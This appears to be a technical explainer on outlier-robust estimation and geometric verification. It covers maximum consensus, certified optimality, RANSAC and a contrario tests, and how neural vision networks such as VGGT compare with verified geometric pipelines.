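Suppose 7 of 12 points lie on the true line *y* = *x*, from (1, 1) to (7, 7). A network has invented the other 5, which lie on the line *y* = 8 − *x*: (1, 7), (2, 6), (3, 5), (5, 3) and (6, 2). Here *n* = 12 and *d* = 2, so the contract requires 7 inliers, exactly the number on the true line. The false line also passes through the true point (4, 4), so it contains 6 points. No false line can contain more, because it can share at most one point with the true line and there are only 5 invented points. The check therefore selects the true line, which contains 7.

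If an invented point at (7, 1) replaces the true point (7, 7), each line has 6 points of its own, but the false line also passes through the true point (4, 4), so it fits 7 and wins. The contract requires slightly more than half of the points to be inliers because a false model can usually fit *d* − 1 inliers in addition to all the outliers. The inliers must outnumber the outliers by enough to offset those *d* − 1 points.

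Repeated measurements reduce that margin. Suppose the original 7 true points include two copies of (4, 4), perhaps because the network reported the same detection twice. The false line also passes through (4, 4), so it has 5 + 2 = 7 points and ties with the true line. With three copies, it has 8 points and beats the true line. The true points still outnumber the false ones by 7 to 5, but the duplicates add no information about the line.

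The same counting can turn maximum consensus into a hard check. If at most *k* measurements are false, any consensus set with at least *k* + *d* members must contain at least *d* inliers, which determine the true model if they are not degenerate. A verifier that accepts only sets at least this large is sound, at least when the measurements are exact. For a line and *k* = 5, it requires 7 points, so it accepts the true line in the first example and would reject the false one.

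In the example with 6 true and 6 false points, this verifier accepts the false line because *k* = 5 is too low. With *k* = 6 it requires 8 points, so it rejects both lines and abstains. The points alone cannot determine the right value of *k*, and the network's record on past images cannot guarantee that a chosen value is right.

### Degenerate inliers

Carlone illustrates degeneracy with the problem of fitting a plane to 15 points, of which 9 are inliers and 6 are outliers. A plane needs three points, so 9 inliers are just enough, since (*n* + *d*)/2 = (15 + 3)/2 = 9. But 4 of the inliers lie on a straight line, and infinitely many planes contain that line. If one of those planes also contains all 6 outliers, as in Carlone's example, its consensus set has 6 + 4 = 10 points, which is larger than the true plane's set of 9.

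Counting inliers would not have revealed this problem, which arises because four of them lie on a line. If no three inliers were aligned, a false plane could contain at most two of them, and only 8 points in total. The four aligned points are perfectly accurate, but they fit the false plane as well as the true one.

Davies and Gather show that a better estimator would not solve the problem. For plane fitting, they consider estimators whose fitted plane tilts or shifts by the same amount as the data when every point is given the same tilt or shift. Let *n* be the number of points and *s* the largest number whose horizontal positions lie on one line. An opponent can break any such estimator by altering (*n* − *s* + 1)/2 points, rounded down. For 15 points, that is 7 when *s* is 2, and 6 when *s* is 4. Carlone's example has 6 outliers.

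### Noisy measurements

With noise, the returned model can differ from the true one, and the contract limits the difference. Carlone assumes a linear measurement model, *y*ᵢ = *A*ᵢᵀ*x*° + ε, in which *x*° is the truth, *A*ᵢ is a known matrix that describes how measurement *i* depends on it, and ε is noise no larger than *c*. If *x̂* is the answer from maximum consensus, then under the same conditions on the inliers,

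‖*x̂* − *x*°‖ ≤ 2*c*√*j* / σ.

Here *j* is a whole number that the user chooses between *d* and the minimum number of inliers in the consensus set, which is twice the total number of inliers, minus *n*. σ measures how well *j* measurements determine the model. Each set of *j* measurements in the consensus set has a matrix formed by stacking its matrices *A*ᵢ. The smallest singular value of this stacked matrix is the least it can stretch a vector of length 1, and σ is the lowest such value across all these sets.

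The bound follows from the overlap in the proof above. At least *j* inliers fit both the true model and the returned one to within *c*, so the two models' predictions for each of them differ by at most 2*c*. The Euclidean norm of *j* such differences is at most 2*c*√*j*. It is also at least σ times the distance between the models, so dividing by σ gives the bound. The user has to take the lowest σ because nobody knows which members of the consensus set are the inliers.

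A line has two unknowns, its height at zero and its slope. Two points at horizontal positions −1 and 1 give σ = √2, so with *j* = 2 the bound is 2*c*. If the positions are −0.01 and 0.01, σ is a hundred times smaller and the bound is 200*c*. The two close points still determine a unique line, but a small error in either height can change its slope greatly.

Carlone proves a similar contract for truncated least squares. To allow for noise, it requires γ/*c*² more inliers than the contract for maximum consensus, where γ is the sum of the inliers' squared residuals under the true model. For example, if 40 inliers have squared residuals that average a tenth of *c*², it requires 4 more inliers.

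In experiments, these bounds proved very cautious. Carlone tested truncated least squares on *rotation search*, which looks for the rotation that aligns two sets of directions. Satellites use it to work out their orientation from the stars, and panorama software uses it to line up photographs. Each test used 50 pairs of slightly noisy directions, with some replaced by random directions. When fewer than half the pairs were outliers, the answer was less than one degree off. But with *j* = 5, the largest value that Carlone searched exhaustively, the bound was larger than the greatest possible difference between two rotations. The bound was much tighter when calculated from the inliers that the estimator had correctly selected, but the true inliers are known only in simulations.

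### When most measurements are false

If more than half the measurements are false and agree with one another, maximum consensus, least trimmed squares and truncated least squares all return the false model. Changing the formula cannot help, because the measurements would look the same if the larger group were true and the smaller one false. Any method that was right in one case would be wrong in the other.

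Measurements can agree on a wrong answer even without an attacker. In Carlone's example, a robot estimates its own motion from points in a camera image. If a large vehicle drives past and fills most of the view, most of the points move with the vehicle. Each of those points may be accurate, and together they fit a rigid motion, but that motion is not the robot's own.

Scattered errors are far less dangerous than coordinated ones. *riMESA* (2026), a paper on mapping by teams of robots, explains that the true inliers cannot be known, so the solver looks for the largest set of mutually consistent measurements. That set is likely to be the true inliers if the outliers are random. Davies and Gather likewise remark that a program may be able to find a few points close to a straight line even when 99% of the data is noise.

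In Carlone's rotation experiments, truncated least squares remained highly accurate at outlier rates far above 50% when the outliers were random directions. Carlone then generated all the outliers from a second rotation, so that they agreed with one another. The estimator then returned the true rotation when outliers were below 50% and the false one when they were above it.

*List-decodable estimation* returns a short list of answers instead of one and, under suitable conditions, guarantees that at least one of them is close to the truth. The list can be short because a fixed set of measurements can contain only a few large groups that disagree with each other. If each group must contain at least a fifth of the measurements and no two groups overlap, there can be at most five groups.

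Carlone adapts an algorithm by Sushrut Karmalkar and colleagues, which gives each measurement a weight between 0 and 1. The weights must add up to the expected number of inliers, and the algorithm minimises the sum of their squares. Suppose 50 measurements form two groups of 25 that support different models. Giving every measurement in one group a weight of 1 makes the sum of squares 25. Giving all 50 measurements a weight of 1/2 makes it 12.5, so the algorithm keeps weight on both groups. It then draws measurements at random in proportion to their weights and adds the model associated with each one to the list.

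If a share α of the measurements are inliers, a list of *N*/α entries includes a good one with probability at least 1 − (1 − α/2)^(*N*/α). For α = 0.2 and *N* = 10, the list has 50 entries and the probability is at least 99.5%. The theorem also requires the inliers to satisfy a strict statistical condition called certifiable anti-concentration, which roughly means that most of them would reveal any error in the model. In Carlone's tests, the simplest version of this condition never held when outliers outnumbered inliers, so the theorem gave no guarantee in the cases it was meant to cover.

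A simplified version of the algorithm, SLIDE, has no guarantee but worked well in tests. When 80% of the measurements came from the false rotation, the most accurate rotation in SLIDE's list was off by less than 4 degrees on average. In another test, five different rotations each generated a fifth of the measurements, and SLIDE recovered all five to within 2.6 degrees. It took about three minutes to process 50 measurements, which is far too slow for a moving robot.

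These error figures are for the entry closest to the truth, which can't be identified without knowing the truth. In practice, a system that receives the list needs other information to choose an entry. For example, the robot watching a passing vehicle could use a sensor on its own wheels to determine which of the listed motions is its own. Without such information, the system can still tell from the list that the measurements support more than one answer, and abstain.

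### Certified optimality is not certified truth

The contract for maximum consensus applies to the best possible model, which can be very hard to find. To fit a line through exact points, a program can try every pair, and 12 points have only 66 pairs. But 100 measurements contain 161,700 sets of 3 and about 10²⁹ sets of 50, and some mapping problems have more than a thousand unknowns. The survey *Advances in Global Solvers for 3D Vision* (2026) classes maximum consensus as NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. In *Outlier-Robust Spatial Perception*, Tzoumas, Antonante and Carlone (2019) prove that, under a widely believed conjecture, no reasonably fast algorithm can always find even a roughly optimal set of measurements to discard. This remains true if the algorithm knows the number of outliers and may discard more measurements than necessary.

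Those results concern the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. Solvers often start from a quick guess, for instance with RANSAC, a method that repeatedly fits models to small random samples. The question is then whether a better model exists that the solver missed. A *convex relaxation* can sometimes settle this. It replaces the hard problem with an easier one that permits every solution of the original and some impossible ones as well. For truncated least squares, the procedure has three steps:

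1. A program solves the relaxed problem and finds its minimum cost, *m*\*. The relaxed problem permits more solutions, so *m*\* cannot be higher than the minimum cost of the original problem, *p*\*.
2. The program converts the relaxed solution into a real candidate model and calculates the candidate's cost, *p̂*. This cannot be lower than *p*\*.
3. It compares the two numbers. Since *m*\* ≤ *p*\* ≤ *p̂*, a match between *m*\* and *p̂* proves that no model has a lower cost than the candidate.

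For the five distances to the wall, an answer of 10 metres has a truncated least squares cost of 6 when *c* = 2. If the relaxed minimum is also 6, the answer is certifiably optimal. If the relaxed minimum is 4, a better answer might exist, so the program cannot certify this one. The relaxation is *tight* when the relaxed minimum equals the answer's cost.

Carlone also proves contracts for the relaxations themselves, which would remove the need to check each solution for a certificate, but they apply only narrowly. The contract for least trimmed squares, even in the strongest version Carlone examined, requires that fewer than 0.45% of measurements be outliers, so it doesn't allow even one outlier among 50 measurements. Another, for maximum consensus, requires certifiable anti-concentration, which the rotation tests met only at outlier rates up to about 10%. With the values from those tests,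 its formula gives an error limit of 1.91*M* at 10% outliers, where *M* is the largest possible size of the true model. Any estimate no larger than *M* is already within 2*M* of the true model, so the contract adds almost nothing. The relaxations perform far better in practice than these theorems guarantee.

A certificate of optimality is a hard check regardless of what proposed the candidate model, but it only guarantees that no other model scores better on the given measurements. If most of those measurements are false and agree with one another, the best-scoring model will also be false.

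In Carlone's experiment with two rotations, the relaxation of truncated least squares remained tight when more than half the measurements came from the false rotation, so the solver could certify a badly wrong answer as optimal. Carlone suggests elsewhere in the monograph that a robot can trust a certified estimate and discard an uncertified one or treat it with caution. The experiment shows that this advice is safe only if the robot has some other reason to believe that most of the measurements are inliers and that the inliers are not degenerate.

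Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly improved solvers and certificates and has changed the contracts little. Huang and colleagues search for the global optimum of truncated losses by repeatedly dividing the space of possible models and discarding regions that cannot contain it. *Fast globally optimal Truncated Least Squares point cloud registration* (2025) does this to align three-dimensional scans when the axis of rotation is known. It warns that methods without guarantees can fail when about 90% of the measurements are outliers or when the scene is symmetrical. Global search avoids missing the optimum, but it cannot determine a square table's orientation if all four possible orientations fit equally well.

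A correct answer can also lack a certificate. *Implementing Robust M-Estimators with Certifiable Factor Graph Optimization* (2026) points out that some relaxations are known to be tight only when the noise is limited, and outliers break that condition. Its method gradually reduces the weight of measurements that fit badly. If this separates the inliers from the outliers, the relaxation of the final reweighted problem may be tight again. Any certificate would then apply to the reweighted problem, so it would depend on the weights being right.

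*Following a Unique Path* (Holmes, Goudar and Barfoot, 2026) presents CP-Cert, a program that makes certificates faster to obtain. A quick solver proposes a candidate, and CP-Cert searches for a mathematical proof that it is optimal, much as a certifying algorithm supplies a witness. CP-Cert ran up to a thousand times faster than programs that solve the relaxation directly. One test was to find an object in a scan that contained two copies of it in different positions, one with 150 points and the other with 50. CP-Cert certified the match with the larger copy, which the researchers had designated as correct, and did not certify the match with the smaller one. If the 150 points had been the fabrication, the measurements and the calculation would have been identical, and CP-Cert would have certified the false match.

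## How does geometric verification reject false image matches?

To compare two photographs, a program finds distinctive points in each, such as window corners, and pairs those that look alike. Each pair is a *match*, a claim that both points show the same physical point. Hand-written programs and neural networks can both propose matches, and both make mistakes, such as pairing a corner of one window with the same corner of the next. *Geometric verification* rejects matches that do not fit a single rigid scene.

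### The epipolar constraint

A window corner seen in the first photograph lies somewhere on a straight ray from the camera through the corner's image point. The photograph does not show how far along the ray the corner is. The ray appears as a straight line in the second photograph, so the corner must appear somewhere on that line. This requirement is the *epipolar constraint*, and the line is the *epipolar line*.

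Let **x** = (*x*, *y*, 1) be the point in the first photograph and **x**′ = (*x*′, *y*′, 1) its match in the second, both in pixels. The constraint is

**x**′ᵀ *F* **x** = 0.

*F* is the *fundamental matrix*, a 3 × 3 table of numbers that depends on the cameras' relative placement and on internal properties such as their focal lengths. Multiplying *F* by **x** gives three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and the constraint becomes *ax*′ + *by*′ + *c* = 0, the equation of a line in the second photograph. The residual of a match is the distance in pixels between **x**′ and that line.

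The simplest case is two identical, level cameras side by side, facing the same way. *F* then has the rows (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 0), and the equation reduces to *y*′ = *y*. A point at (412, 300) can match (362, 300), but a match at (362, 340) is 40 pixels off the line *y*′ = 300 and must be false.

Checking a factorisation needs only multiplication, but checking a match also requires the matrix *F*, which is usually unknown. The program therefore has to estimate *F* from the same matches it is testing. Seven matches are enough to narrow *F* down to at most three matrices. *Snapshot of Algebraic Vision* (2022) explains that if the cameras' internal properties are known, five matches narrow the geometry down to a finite number of solutions.

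### RANSAC

A single false match can ruin a least squares estimate, and discarding the worst-fitting measurement and refitting does not reliably help. Fischler and Bolles (1981), in *Random Sample Consensus*, give an example with seven points, six of them good and one far out to the side. The bad point pulls the fitted line so strongly that the procedure discards three good points in turn and keeps the bad one.

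Their alternative, RANSAC, starts from as few measurements as possible. Applied to matches, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the smallest size that determines the model, such as five matches.
2. Compute the model that fits the sample exactly. If there are several, test each one.
3. Count the matches in the model's consensus set, using a fixed tolerance.
4. Repeat with new samples and keep the model with the largest consensus set.
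5. Refit the model to its whole consensus set, for example by least squares.
6. Accept the model if its consensus set reaches a required size. Otherwise, return no answer.

Fischler and Bolles's procedure stops as soon as it finds a large enough consensus set. If no set is large enough, it either reports failure or uses the largest one. The second option removes the hard check. In *VSAC*, Ivashechkin, Barath and Matas (2021) criticise estimators of this type for always returning a model, even when the two photographs show different places.

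### How many samples to draw

RANSAC needs at least one sample without a false match. Let *w* be the share of matches that are inliers and *s* the sample size. A sample contains only inliers with probability *w*ˢ, so the probability that all of *N* samples contain at least one outlier is (1 − *w*ˢ)ᴺ. To succeed with probability *p*, this must be no more than 1 − *p*. Taking logarithms gives

*N* = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *w*ˢ).

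For *p* = 0.99 and *s* = 5, *N* is about 146 when half the matches are inliers and about 14,400 when a fifth are. For *s* = 7, *N* rises to 588 and about 360,000, which is why RANSAC uses the smallest possible samples. In practice *w* is unknown, so programs estimate it from the largest consensus set found so far and lower *N* whenever they find a larger one.

The formula contains an error that most software has inherited. It treats every draw within a sample as having the same chance *w* of being an inlier, but each inlier drawn leaves fewer inliers among the remaining matches. Schönberger, Larsson and Pollefeys (2025), in *Fixing the RANSAC Stopping Criterion*, replace *w*ˢ with the exact probability. If *m* of the *n* matches are inliers, this is

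(*m* / *n*) × ((*m* − 1) / (*n* − 1)) × … × ((*m* − *s* + 1) / (*n* − *s* + 1)).

With 50 matches, 10 of them inliers, and *s* = 5, the exact probability that a sample contains only inliers is 0.00012, while the approximation gives 0.00032. Drawing 14,400 samples therefore produces at least one all-inlier sample 82% of the time instead of the intended 99%, and reaching 99% takes about 38,700 samples. With 20 matches and 4 inliers, the approximation still gives 14,400 samples, although there are too few inliers to fill a sample of five.

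Schönberger and colleagues listed 22 open-source projects that use RANSAC and found the exact probability in only two. Moisan, Moulon and Monasse (2016), in *Fundamental Matrix of a Stereo Pair, with A Contrario Elimination of Outliers*, had already called the usual formula "optimistic" and published a correction for programs that can draw the same match twice. The gain from the exact rule shrinks as the number of matches grows. On real photographs with 20 matches per pair and a 95% target, the rule raised one accuracy score for fundamental matrices from 8.6 to 9.0 out of 100. With 100 matches, the gain was below 1% of the score, and with 1,000 it disappeared.

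Even the exact rule assumes that a sample of inliers always produces a good model. *Condition numbers in multiview geometry, instability in relative pose estimation, and RANSAC* (Fan, Kileel and Kimia, 2023) shows that RANSAC can fail even without outliers, because some sets of five or seven accurate matches turn tiny position errors into large errors in the model. The paper's experiments suggest that repeated sampling also helps by finding sets that don't magnify errors in this way.

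RANSAC misses true models when it draws too few samples. A procedure that ends with a hard check will then usually abstain unnecessarily, while one that always returns its best model may give a wrong answer.

### The tolerance

Fischler and Bolles suggest measuring typical errors and setting the tolerance in step 3 one or two standard deviations above the average error. According to *Less Biased Noise Scale Estimation for Threshold-Robust RANSAC* (2025), different images and models need different tolerances, but people typically set a single value by hand.

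Replacing the count with a more refined score reduces the problem only slightly. In *RANSAC Scoring Done Right*, Pritts, Seegräber and Köser (2026) report that several popular scores, including truncated squared error, perform almost identically when their tolerances are well tuned, and that only plain counting is measurably worse. Their own score averages over all possible noise levels, so it needs no tolerance. It does need the width of the region over which outliers are spread, but an error in that width matters much less. Overestimating it tenfold widens the effective tolerance by only 24% to 45%.

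### How many agreeing matches are enough?

Fischler and Bolles considered five agreeing matches, beyond those used to fit the model, enough for better than 95% confidence. They assumed that any one match has less than an even chance of agreeing with a wrong model, so the probability that all five agree is below 1/2⁵, or about 3%. But this calculation covers only one wrong model and five particular matches. RANSAC tries thousands of models and accepts agreement from any five of the remaining matches, so the chance that some wrong model passes is higher.

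Suppose a program has 100 matches between two unrelated photographs, each 1,000 pixels square, and every match pairs a point in the first with a random place in the second. A match agrees with a model if its point in the second photograph lies within 2 pixels of the epipolar line, in a band 4 pixels wide. The line is at most as long as the diagonal, about 1,414 pixels, so the band covers at most 5,657 of the million pixels. The probability *q* that a random match agrees is therefore at most 0.0057.

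A model fitted to seven matches leaves 93 others. For at least 15 of them to agree with the model, every match in some group of 15 must fall in the band. There are about 8 × 10¹⁶ such groups, and the probability that all 15 matches in a given group fall in the band is at most *q*¹⁵, or about 2 × 10⁻³⁴. The chance that at least 15 matches agree with a single model is therefore at most 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

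The 100 matches contain about 16 billion different samples of seven, and each gives up to three models, so there are at most 48 billion models to try. Multiplying by that number gives the expected number of models that would pass if the program tried them all:

| Further matches that must agree | Chance for one model, at most | Expected number of models that pass, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 14 million |
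| 10 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 13 |
| 15 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |

Requiring 5 further matches gives almost no protection, but requiring 15 keeps the probability of a false acceptance below one in a million, however many samples the program draws. Doubling the width of the tolerance band doubles *q*, which multiplies the probability for 15 matches by 2¹⁵, or 32,768, and raises it to about 0.02.

With 15 further matches, the consensus set has 22 of the 100 matches. The worst-case contracts for maximum consensus would require more than half of the matches to be inliers, because they let an opponent choose the outliers. This calculation can accept a much smaller set because it assumes false matches are random.

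### The a contrario method

The *a contrario* method turns this calculation into an acceptance rule. It starts from the hypothesis that all the matches are random and computes the *number of false alarms* (NFA), a bound on how many models at least as convincing as the one found would be expected by chance. The program accepts a model only if this number is small. In Moisan, Moulon and Monasse (2012), in *Automatic Homographic Registration of a Pair of Images*, the general formula has a factor for each choice the program could have made. For a fundamental matrix with *k* matches in its consensus set, it can be rearranged as

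NFA = 3 × C(*n*, 7) × C(*n* − 7, *k* − 7) × *q*ᵏ⁻⁷ × (*n* − 7),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The first two factors count the models, and the next two bound the chance that *k* − 7 further matches agree with one of them. These four factors give the 7 × 10⁻⁷ in the table.

The last factor corrects for the number of tolerances tried. Ordinary RANSAC uses a fixed tolerance, whereas this program sorts the matches by residual, tries each residual in turn as the tolerance, and keeps the one that gives the lowest NFA. With 100 matches it tries up to 93 tolerances, so the NFA in the example is about 7 × 10⁻⁵. Because *q* shrinks with the tolerance, a few very precise matches can count as much as many loose ones.

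Real pairs of photographs can pass by an enormous margin. In one pair that Moisan and colleagues tested in 2016, 96 of 99 matches agreed to within 2.1 pixels, and the number of false alarms (NFA) was about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. The usual limit is 1, but in their 2012 paper they called 10⁻³ more reasonable for deciding whether two photographs show the same scene. At that limit, 1,000 pairs with purely random matches would produce at most one false acceptance on average.

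An NFA of 10⁻¹⁷⁴ rules out the possibility that random matches happened to line up, but it is not the probability that the model is wrong. According to *Recovery of epipolar geometry from 2D point matches* (2007), a web page for the original program, if no real correspondence exists "it won't return one by accident". The matches could still be wrong for a common reason.

### Independence

The factor *q*¹⁵ is correct only if the false matches are independent. If the 15 matches instead form three tight clusters of five, then whenever one match in a cluster is in the band, the others almost certainly are too. The probability is then closer to *q*³, which is about 10²⁷ times larger than *q*¹⁵.

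Clusters like this are common. In one of the 2016 tests, the matching software paired a single point in the right-hand photograph with 16 points in the left. All epipolar lines in a photograph pass through one point, the *epipole*, which is where the other camera would appear. RANSAC found a wrong model that put the epipole exactly on the repeated point, so all 16 matches satisfied the constraint perfectly. These and five other matches formed a consensus set of 21, which had an extremely low NFA.

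Moisan and colleagues prevent this failure with another invariant, *chirality*, which requires every observed point to be in front of both cameras. Testing it takes little computation. In another pair of photographs, it eliminated 158 of the first 173 models before the program had counted any consensus sets.

Ivashechkin and colleagues count only one match from each cluster, because clustered matches are not independent. They also exclude the sampled matches used to compute the model, which fit it by construction, and any match close to the epipole. They use the bad models RANSAC has already tried to estimate how many independent matches fit a wrong model. They then calculate the chance that the best of *N* wrong models would do as well as the one returned. On 500 pairs of photographs that showed no common scene, this rule detected 99% to 100% of the failures for fundamental matrices. When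 they counted every match instead, it detected 85% of failures after about 100 RANSAC iterations and 78% after about 100,000.

The calculation also assumes that a false match is equally likely to land anywhere in the photograph, but real images have empty regions, such as the sky, where software finds no points to match. In one of the 2016 tests, such regions and a cluster of wrong matches around the top of a statue led the program to accept a wrong model with 175 of 437 matches and a tolerance of 41 pixels. In *A New A Contrario Approach*, Espuny, Monasse and Moisan replace the uniform assumption with an estimate of where the points in each image lie. This makes *q* more realistic but doesn't make the matches independent, because repeated architecture can still shift a whole group of them in the same way.

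The same question arises when a neural network supplies the measurements. *Cross-View Localization via Redundant Sliced Observations and A-Contrario Validation* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes Slice-Loc, a system that locates a vehicle by comparing a street-level panorama with an aerial image. Slice-Loc cuts the panorama into slices, has a network locate each slice separately, and uses the number of false alarms (NFA) to test whether the results are consistent with one another. After it discards the results that fail, fewer than 3% of the remaining errors exceed 10 metres. The slices come from one panorama and pass through one network, so a single cause could shift several of the location estimates together, although the paper describes the slices as independent observations.

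### What the constraint leaves open

Even when the program has found the right *F*, the constraint checks only how far a point is from its epipolar line, so it cannot detect a point that is in the wrong place along the line. For the two level cameras, (412, 300) could match either (362, 300) or (312, 300), since both are at height 300. If the cameras are 1 metre apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the first match puts the point 20 metres away and the second puts it 10 metres away.

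Such errors are more common than the random estimate suggests, because buildings often have features arranged in rows. When a camera moves horizontally along a street, the epipolar lines can run along a row of windows, so a match to the wrong window passes the check. Moisan and colleagues show three plainly wrong matches in a street scene that their program counted as inliers for this reason. A true model can therefore still have false matches in its consensus set.

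Flat scenes cause a different problem. If every matched point lies on one plane, such as a wall, a mapping called a *homography* sends each point in the first photograph to a single point in the second. Any point in the second photograph can then serve as the epipole, with a line drawn from it through each mapped point. Every choice gives a fundamental matrix that fits all the matches, so the matches are degenerate in the sense used for fitting planes and lines. In one test, most of the matches lay on the flat surface of a book that filled much of the picture. The program returned a wrong matrix and rejected the few matches outside the book, although most of those were correct. A separate test for planes can detect this problem. Ivashechkin and colleagues, for example, require enough independent matches that lie off the plane and still agree with the model.

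A camera that turns without moving gives no usable epipolar constraint. With no distance between the two camera positions, every entry of *F* is zero, and the equation becomes 0 = 0 for any match, true or false. The constraint is almost as weak when the movement is very small. If the level cameras were 1 centimetre apart, a point 20 metres away would shift by half a pixel, well inside a tolerance of 2 pixels. The program could then fit nearly any direction of movement to the matches, so a large consensus set would not be evidence that the direction it returned was right.

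For flat scenes and pure rotations, the program can apply a stricter check by testing for a homography instead. A homography predicts a point rather than a line, so a random match passes only if it lands within 2 pixels of that point. In the 1,000-pixel image, that is about 450 times less likely than landing in the longest band. The check also constrains position in both directions, so it would reject a match to the wrong window on a flat façade, as long as the program has found the right homography.

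## How well has geometric verification worked around neural networks?

Image search was an early large-scale use of geometric verification. In 2007 James Philbin and colleagues at Oxford built a system that searched a large collection of photographs for a chosen building. It ranked the photographs by how many small visual features they shared with the query, then re-ranked the top results by how many of those features fitted a single geometric transformation. A photograph with the right features in the wrong arrangement moved down the list. Mistakes do less harm in image search, where people can skip a wrong result, than when a vehicle or robot acts on the answer.

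### Locating a camera

A camera's *pose* is its position and orientation. From the mid-2010s, researchers trained networks to output a pose directly from one photograph of a known place, without matching any points. In *Understanding the Limitations of CNN-based Absolute Camera Pose Regression* (2019), Sattler, Zhou and colleagues compared these networks with pipelines that match points in the photograph to a 3D model of the place, then use RANSAC to find the pose supported by the most matches. They also tested DenseVLAD, a simple search method that returns the pose of the most similar stored photograph. The table gives median position errors in metres for five scenes in Cambridge.

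| Method | King's College | Old Hospital | Shop Façade | St Mary's Church | Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoseNet (network outputs the pose) | 0.99 | 2.17 | 1.05 | 1.49 | 20.7 |
| DenseVLAD (search only) | 2.80 | 4.01 | 1.11 | 2.31 | 5.16 |
| Active Search (matching and RANSAC) | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| DSAC++ (network and RANSAC) | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.13 | no result |

No network that output a pose directly beat the search methods consistently. DSAC++ instead uses a network to predict the 3D position of each image patch, and RANSAC then looks for a pose that fits the predictions. DSAC++ had the lowest error in all four scenes where it has a result, so using a network doesn't by itself make a system inaccurate.

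Sattler and colleagues attribute the errors to how these networks compute a pose. The last layer adds up a fixed set of movements, with weights that depend on the photograph. If all the training photographs come from positions along one line, the network can fit them with movements that all point along that line, and every pose it outputs will then lie on it. The researchers trained two networks on photographs taken while riding up an escalator and tested them on photographs from the neighbouring escalator. Both networks placed the test photographs on the escalator they had been trained on, while Active Search located them well. In another scene, Active Search found too few matches for photographs whose viewpoints differed too much from the training photographs, and it returned no pose for them.

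More training data helped less than geometry did. On a synthetic copy of the Shop Façade scene, increasing the training set from 203 images to 9,412 reduced the median error of one network, MapNet, from 1.07 metres to 0.33. Active Search, a geometric method, had an error of 0.01 metres with the original 203 images. These experiments compare whole pipelines, and RANSAC both computes the pose and rejects bad matches, so the results don't show how much of the advantage comes from rejection alone.

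*Reassessing the Limitations of CNN Methods for Camera Pose Regression* (2021) reports that networks usually do better when they predict a pose relative to a known photograph. It also reports that networks that predict 3D positions, such as DSAC++, are very accurate in small scenes but fail to converge in larger ones. More recent networks take several photographs at once and need no earlier model of the place.

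### Loop closure in robot mapping

A robot that maps its surroundings estimates its motion one step at a time, and small errors add up. When it returns to a place it has already seen, it can correct this drift with a *loop closure*, a constraint that ties its current position to the earlier one.

A false loop closure can ruin a map. Suppose a robot drives 100 metres down a straight corridor in steps of 1 metre, and a false match identifies the far end as the starting point. If the mapping program minimises the sum of squared errors and gives the match the same weight as each step, it shortens every step to about 1 centimetre, which makes the corridor about 1 metre long on the map.

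Mapping systems therefore usually let a search method propose loop closures and use RANSAC to verify them. Büchner, Dahiya and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Loop Closure Detection Through Deep Graph Consensus*, tested this arrangement on three off-road drives in which many places look alike. They measured how many true loop closures each method could accept without accepting any false ones. They also introduced LoopGNN, a network that compares an image with a group of similar images at once.

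| Method | Average precision | True closures accepted with no false ones |
|---|---|---|
| VLAD (search only) | 70.9% | 0.0% |
| XFeat (neural keypoints) and RANSAC | 85.9% | 28.9% |
| LoopGNN | 84.6% | 45.5% |
| LoopGNN and RANSAC | 94.4% | 79.1% |

Search alone could not meet the standard, because at least one false candidate scored as high as the best true one. Adding RANSAC to neural keypoints made it possible to accept some closures, but the threshold had to be so strict that it rejected 71% of the true ones. LoopGNN and RANSAC did much better together than either alone, which suggests that they make different mistakes.

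The figures in the last column are the best that each method could have achieved. The researchers used the correct answers to find the thresholds, and a threshold that admits no false closures on these drives could admit one on another drive. The percentages also exclude closures outside the most similar 1% of images, which contained only a fraction of the true closures.

### Networks with no verification stage

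VGGT (Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer) is a 2025 network that takes one or more photographs and outputs the camera poses and the 3D structure of the scene in a single pass. It replaces most of the older pipeline, including the step that tests matches against the epipolar constraint. VGGT gives a confidence value for the depth and 3D position of each pixel but none for the camera poses.

In *An Evaluation of DUSt3R/MASt3R/VGGT 3D Reconstruction on Photogrammetric Aerial Blocks*, Wu, Landgraf and colleagues (2025) compared three related networks, VGGT, DUSt3R and MASt3R, with COLMAP, a widely used program that verifies matches and builds the scene from them. VGGT returned a pose for every photograph, while COLMAP did so in only 67% of cases. About 20% of the poses from DUSt3R and MASt3R were far off, some by several hundred metres.

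Wu and colleagues also reduced the overlap between photographs in sets of 38 and counted the poses within 1 metre and 10 degrees of the truth. COLMAP's success rates ranged from 11% to 64%. Of the three networks, only VGGT produced any poses this accurate, and it produced few.

In its best results, COLMAP had the advantage of using the photographs at full resolution, whereas the networks could handle only images about 500 pixels across. With only one or two photographs, COLMAP often returned nothing useful, but the networks could still build a 3D model, with average errors as low as about 0.4 metres.

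### Does VGGT's confidence reveal its failures?

In *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?*, Srinivasan and Nordström (2026) tested VGGT on HardMatch, a set of deliberately difficult image pairs. Some show the same place from the air and from the ground, in different seasons, or in a photograph and a drawing. They excluded pairs with moving subjects or fewer than eight hand-marked matches, which left 903.

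Each answer was graded by how far the marked points lay from the epipolar lines implied by VGGT's predicted cameras. A pair counted as a failure if the median distance was more than 50 pixels, about 5% of the image width. VGGT failed on 34.9% of pairs at this limit and on 63.7% at a limit of 10 pixels.

The researchers then trained a *probe*, a simple linear classifier that takes a network's internal values as input and leaves the network unchanged. The probe estimated the risk of failure from values in one of VGGT's last layers. They tested it only on image categories absent from its training data, and repeated the experiment with a second network, π³. The scores in the table are ROC-AUC values, which give the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing would give 50%.

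| | VGGT | π³ |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that fail | 34.9% | 34.6% |
| ROC-AUC of the network's own confidence | 79.7% | 62.2% |
| ROC-AUC of a classifier trained on all its outputs | 77.7% | 76.9% |
| ROC-AUC of the probe | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| Failures in the more confident half | 12.2% | 27.3% |
| ROC-AUC of confidence in that half | 69.9% | 52.8% |
| ROC-AUC of the probe in that half | 90.0% | 92.7% |

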